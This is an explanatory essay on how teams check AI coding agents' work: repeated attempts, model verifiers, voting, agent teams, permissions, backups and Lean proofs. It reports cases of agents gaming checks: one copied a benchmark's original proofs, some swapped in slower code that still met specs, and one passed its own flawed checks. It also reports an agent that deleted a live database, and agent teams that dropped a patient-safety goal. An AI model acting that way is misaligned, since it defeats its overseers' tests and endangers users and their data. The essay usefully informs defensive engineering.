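Since an agent's output is partly random, a team can run it several times and keep the best patch. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a small open model ran eight times on each task. Each run produced a patch and some tests, and the system chose a patch by running each run's tests on the other runs' patches. Single runs solved between 334 and 343 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the chosen patches solved 374. At least one of the eight patches was right on 408 tasks, so the selection achieved about half of the possible gain over a single run, using roughly eight times the computation.

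Using a model to choose among patches produced a smaller gain. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one of three patches for each task, one from each of three other models. Its choices solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. Perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. Both experiments used SWE-bench Verified, so flaws in its tests affect these figures.

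More attempts cannot help when they all contain the same mistake, which happens often. All ten models failed on the first try at 16% of Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one.

A more expensive approach is to keep several versions of a program, run them all and use the answer that most of them give. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this with 48 agent-written versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on a million random inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many versions contained the same geometrical error: they drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called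 for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad version accounted for more than half of the single-version failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting therefore protects well against an unusually bad version, but much less well against a mistake that most versions share.

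### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a job among several agents can reduce checking. It compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

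With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not predict how a team of the same model would do on another.

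Each coder in the sepsis teams tended to stay within its own part of the job. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the newer models on the sepsis task. In the best arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. In nearly every case, these teams came close to the single agent's results or exceeded them. All the models came from Anthropic, and there were only two programming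 tasks, but naming one agent to test the whole program takes little effort.

### Limited permissions and tested backups

With permissions, the operating system or hosting company checks which account sent a command and refuses it if that account lacks the right. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the code. The PocketOS agent meant to delete part of a test system but deleted the live database. Its request would have failed if its account had been able to reach only the test system.

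The evidence for permissions comes mainly from accidents like that one, so we have no good figure for how many accidents permissions prevent. Researchers have needed such limits even in experiments. During a trial run for *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write proofs about Rust programs, GPT-6 Sol in 11 attempts downloaded the original project and copied its proofs. The researchers then restricted access. They also stopped every attempt after four hours or $5 of spending.

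An agent that can do useful work can usually do some damage, so a team also needs backups. Several of the accidents in the previous section were worse because the agent could delete the backups too, or because the backups were incomplete. A team can guard against deletion by storing a copy under an account that the agent can't use. To find out whether the copy is complete, the team has to restore it to a spare machine from time to time and see whether the program runs. Even then, a shop that backs up its data every night can lose up to a day's orders. And if a faulty patch records wrong prices for three weeks and the shop keeps only two weeks of backups, every backup will contain wrong prices.

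### Proving that code meets a specification

Tests check some inputs. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input at once. Here is an example in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The function works out what a customer pays after a discount, with both amounts in pence:

```lean
-- Code
def pay (price off : Nat) : Nat :=
  if off ≤ price then price - off else 0

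-- Specification: nobody pays more than the full price
def Spec (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ price off, f price off ≤ price

-- Proof that the code meets the specification
theorem pay_ok : Spec pay := by
  intro price off
  unfold pay
  split
  · exact Nat.sub_le price off
  · exact Nat.zero_le price
```

Nat means a whole number from zero up, and ∀ means "for every". The proof starts with an arbitrary price and discount and splits into the two branches of the "if". The customer pays the price minus some amount in the first branch and nothing in the second, and neither can be more than the price. Lean checks each step. If an agent had typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, the first step would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

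Writing such proofs for real programs used to take experts years, so few projects tried. AI has changed this quickly. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, with more than three million lines of Lean.

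Success rates depend on how much of the work people have already done. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, asked agents to prove statements that experts had written. *AutoSpec* (2026) supplied both the program and its specification. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, supplied specifications for whole repositories and left the agent to write the code. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, started from programming problems in ordinary English.

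| What the AI writes | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of existing statements | 4,257 statements in Coq about a logic for reasoning about programs | Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them |
| Proofs for existing programs | 159 programs with specifications | Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% |
| Code and proofs | 43 repositories in Lean | GPT-5.5 completed 27 |
| Specification, code and proofs | 687 problems, solved in Dafny and translated into Rust | 7.8% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded |

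The tasks and models differ, so the table doesn't measure how much harder it is to write the specification. The repository results also come from models older than today's best. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in that test, but a repository counted only if the model proved every specification in it. Most of the effort went into the proofs. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code for a repository and more than 1,000 lines of proof.

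### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as useful as its specification. The specification in the example requires only that nobody pays more than the full price, so a function that always returns zero satisfies it, even though customers would pay nothing. It needs a second condition, that the payment plus the discount equals the price whenever the discount is no larger than the price. Even then, if staff enter 10 to mean 10% and the function treats it as 10 pence, the proof still holds and customers get the wrong discount.

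AI-written specifications often omit what a program's result should be. Vempaty and colleagues repeated an earlier method in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement about what the result should be. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The method's example prompt had no statements about results either, so a better prompt might have produced more of them. The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

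A specification may also leave out speed. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met every specification and might be acceptable in some programs, but it would be a poor choice for one that has to answer thousands of customers a second.

Other faults lie outside the part of the program that the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, by feeding it unusual inputs. According to a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in the supporting software that runs every Lean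 program.

The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug that a newer version fixes. Such bugs are rare, but an agent trying to produce a proof might find one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends extra tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI wrote.

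*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, that wrote tens of thousands of lines of verified software for checking other programs' answers. In each failure the paper describes, the agent's own checks had passed. Independent reviewers and tests that the agents couldn't influence found the faults. In one case, the proof was valid, but the code that printed the answer could print the wrong one.

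### Choosing a method for the software

The methods cost very different amounts and suit different kinds of software:

| Method | Main cost | Best suited to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tests after every change | Writing tests and retiring old ones | Any program that people will keep changing | Cases nobody thought of |
| Review by a second model | Low for each patch, plus time spent on false alarms | A first look at every patch | Faults that both models overlook |
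| Several attempts | One more run for each attempt | Short tasks with good tests | Mistakes that all the attempts share |
| Permissions and backups | Setting up accounts and practising recovery | Live systems and stored data | Faulty code that people release |
| Formal verification | A precise specification and very long proofs | Encryption, file formats and other code with exact, stable requirements | Anything outside the specification |

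For the online shop, running all the tests and restricting the agent's account would be worth the trouble from the first day. A proof might be worthwhile for the function that calculates payments, but not for the page layout, which changes every month and can't be described in logic. If the shop uses an encryption library that other people have proved correct, the shop's owner benefits from their proofs without paying for them.

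None of these methods reliably catches a change that violates an unstated requirement. Suppose the shop's owner wants lowercase discount codes to stay invalid but has never said so, and an agent fixing the bug with spaces also makes the checkout accept lowercase codes, as many shops do. The old tests pass because none of them covers this. A second model would probably judge the change to be sensible, and other attempts at the fix might include it too. The agent has permission to edit the checkout, and a proof would show that the code does what the agent intended. The team will learn of the mistake only if somebody describes the change to the owner before release or the owner notices it afterwards.
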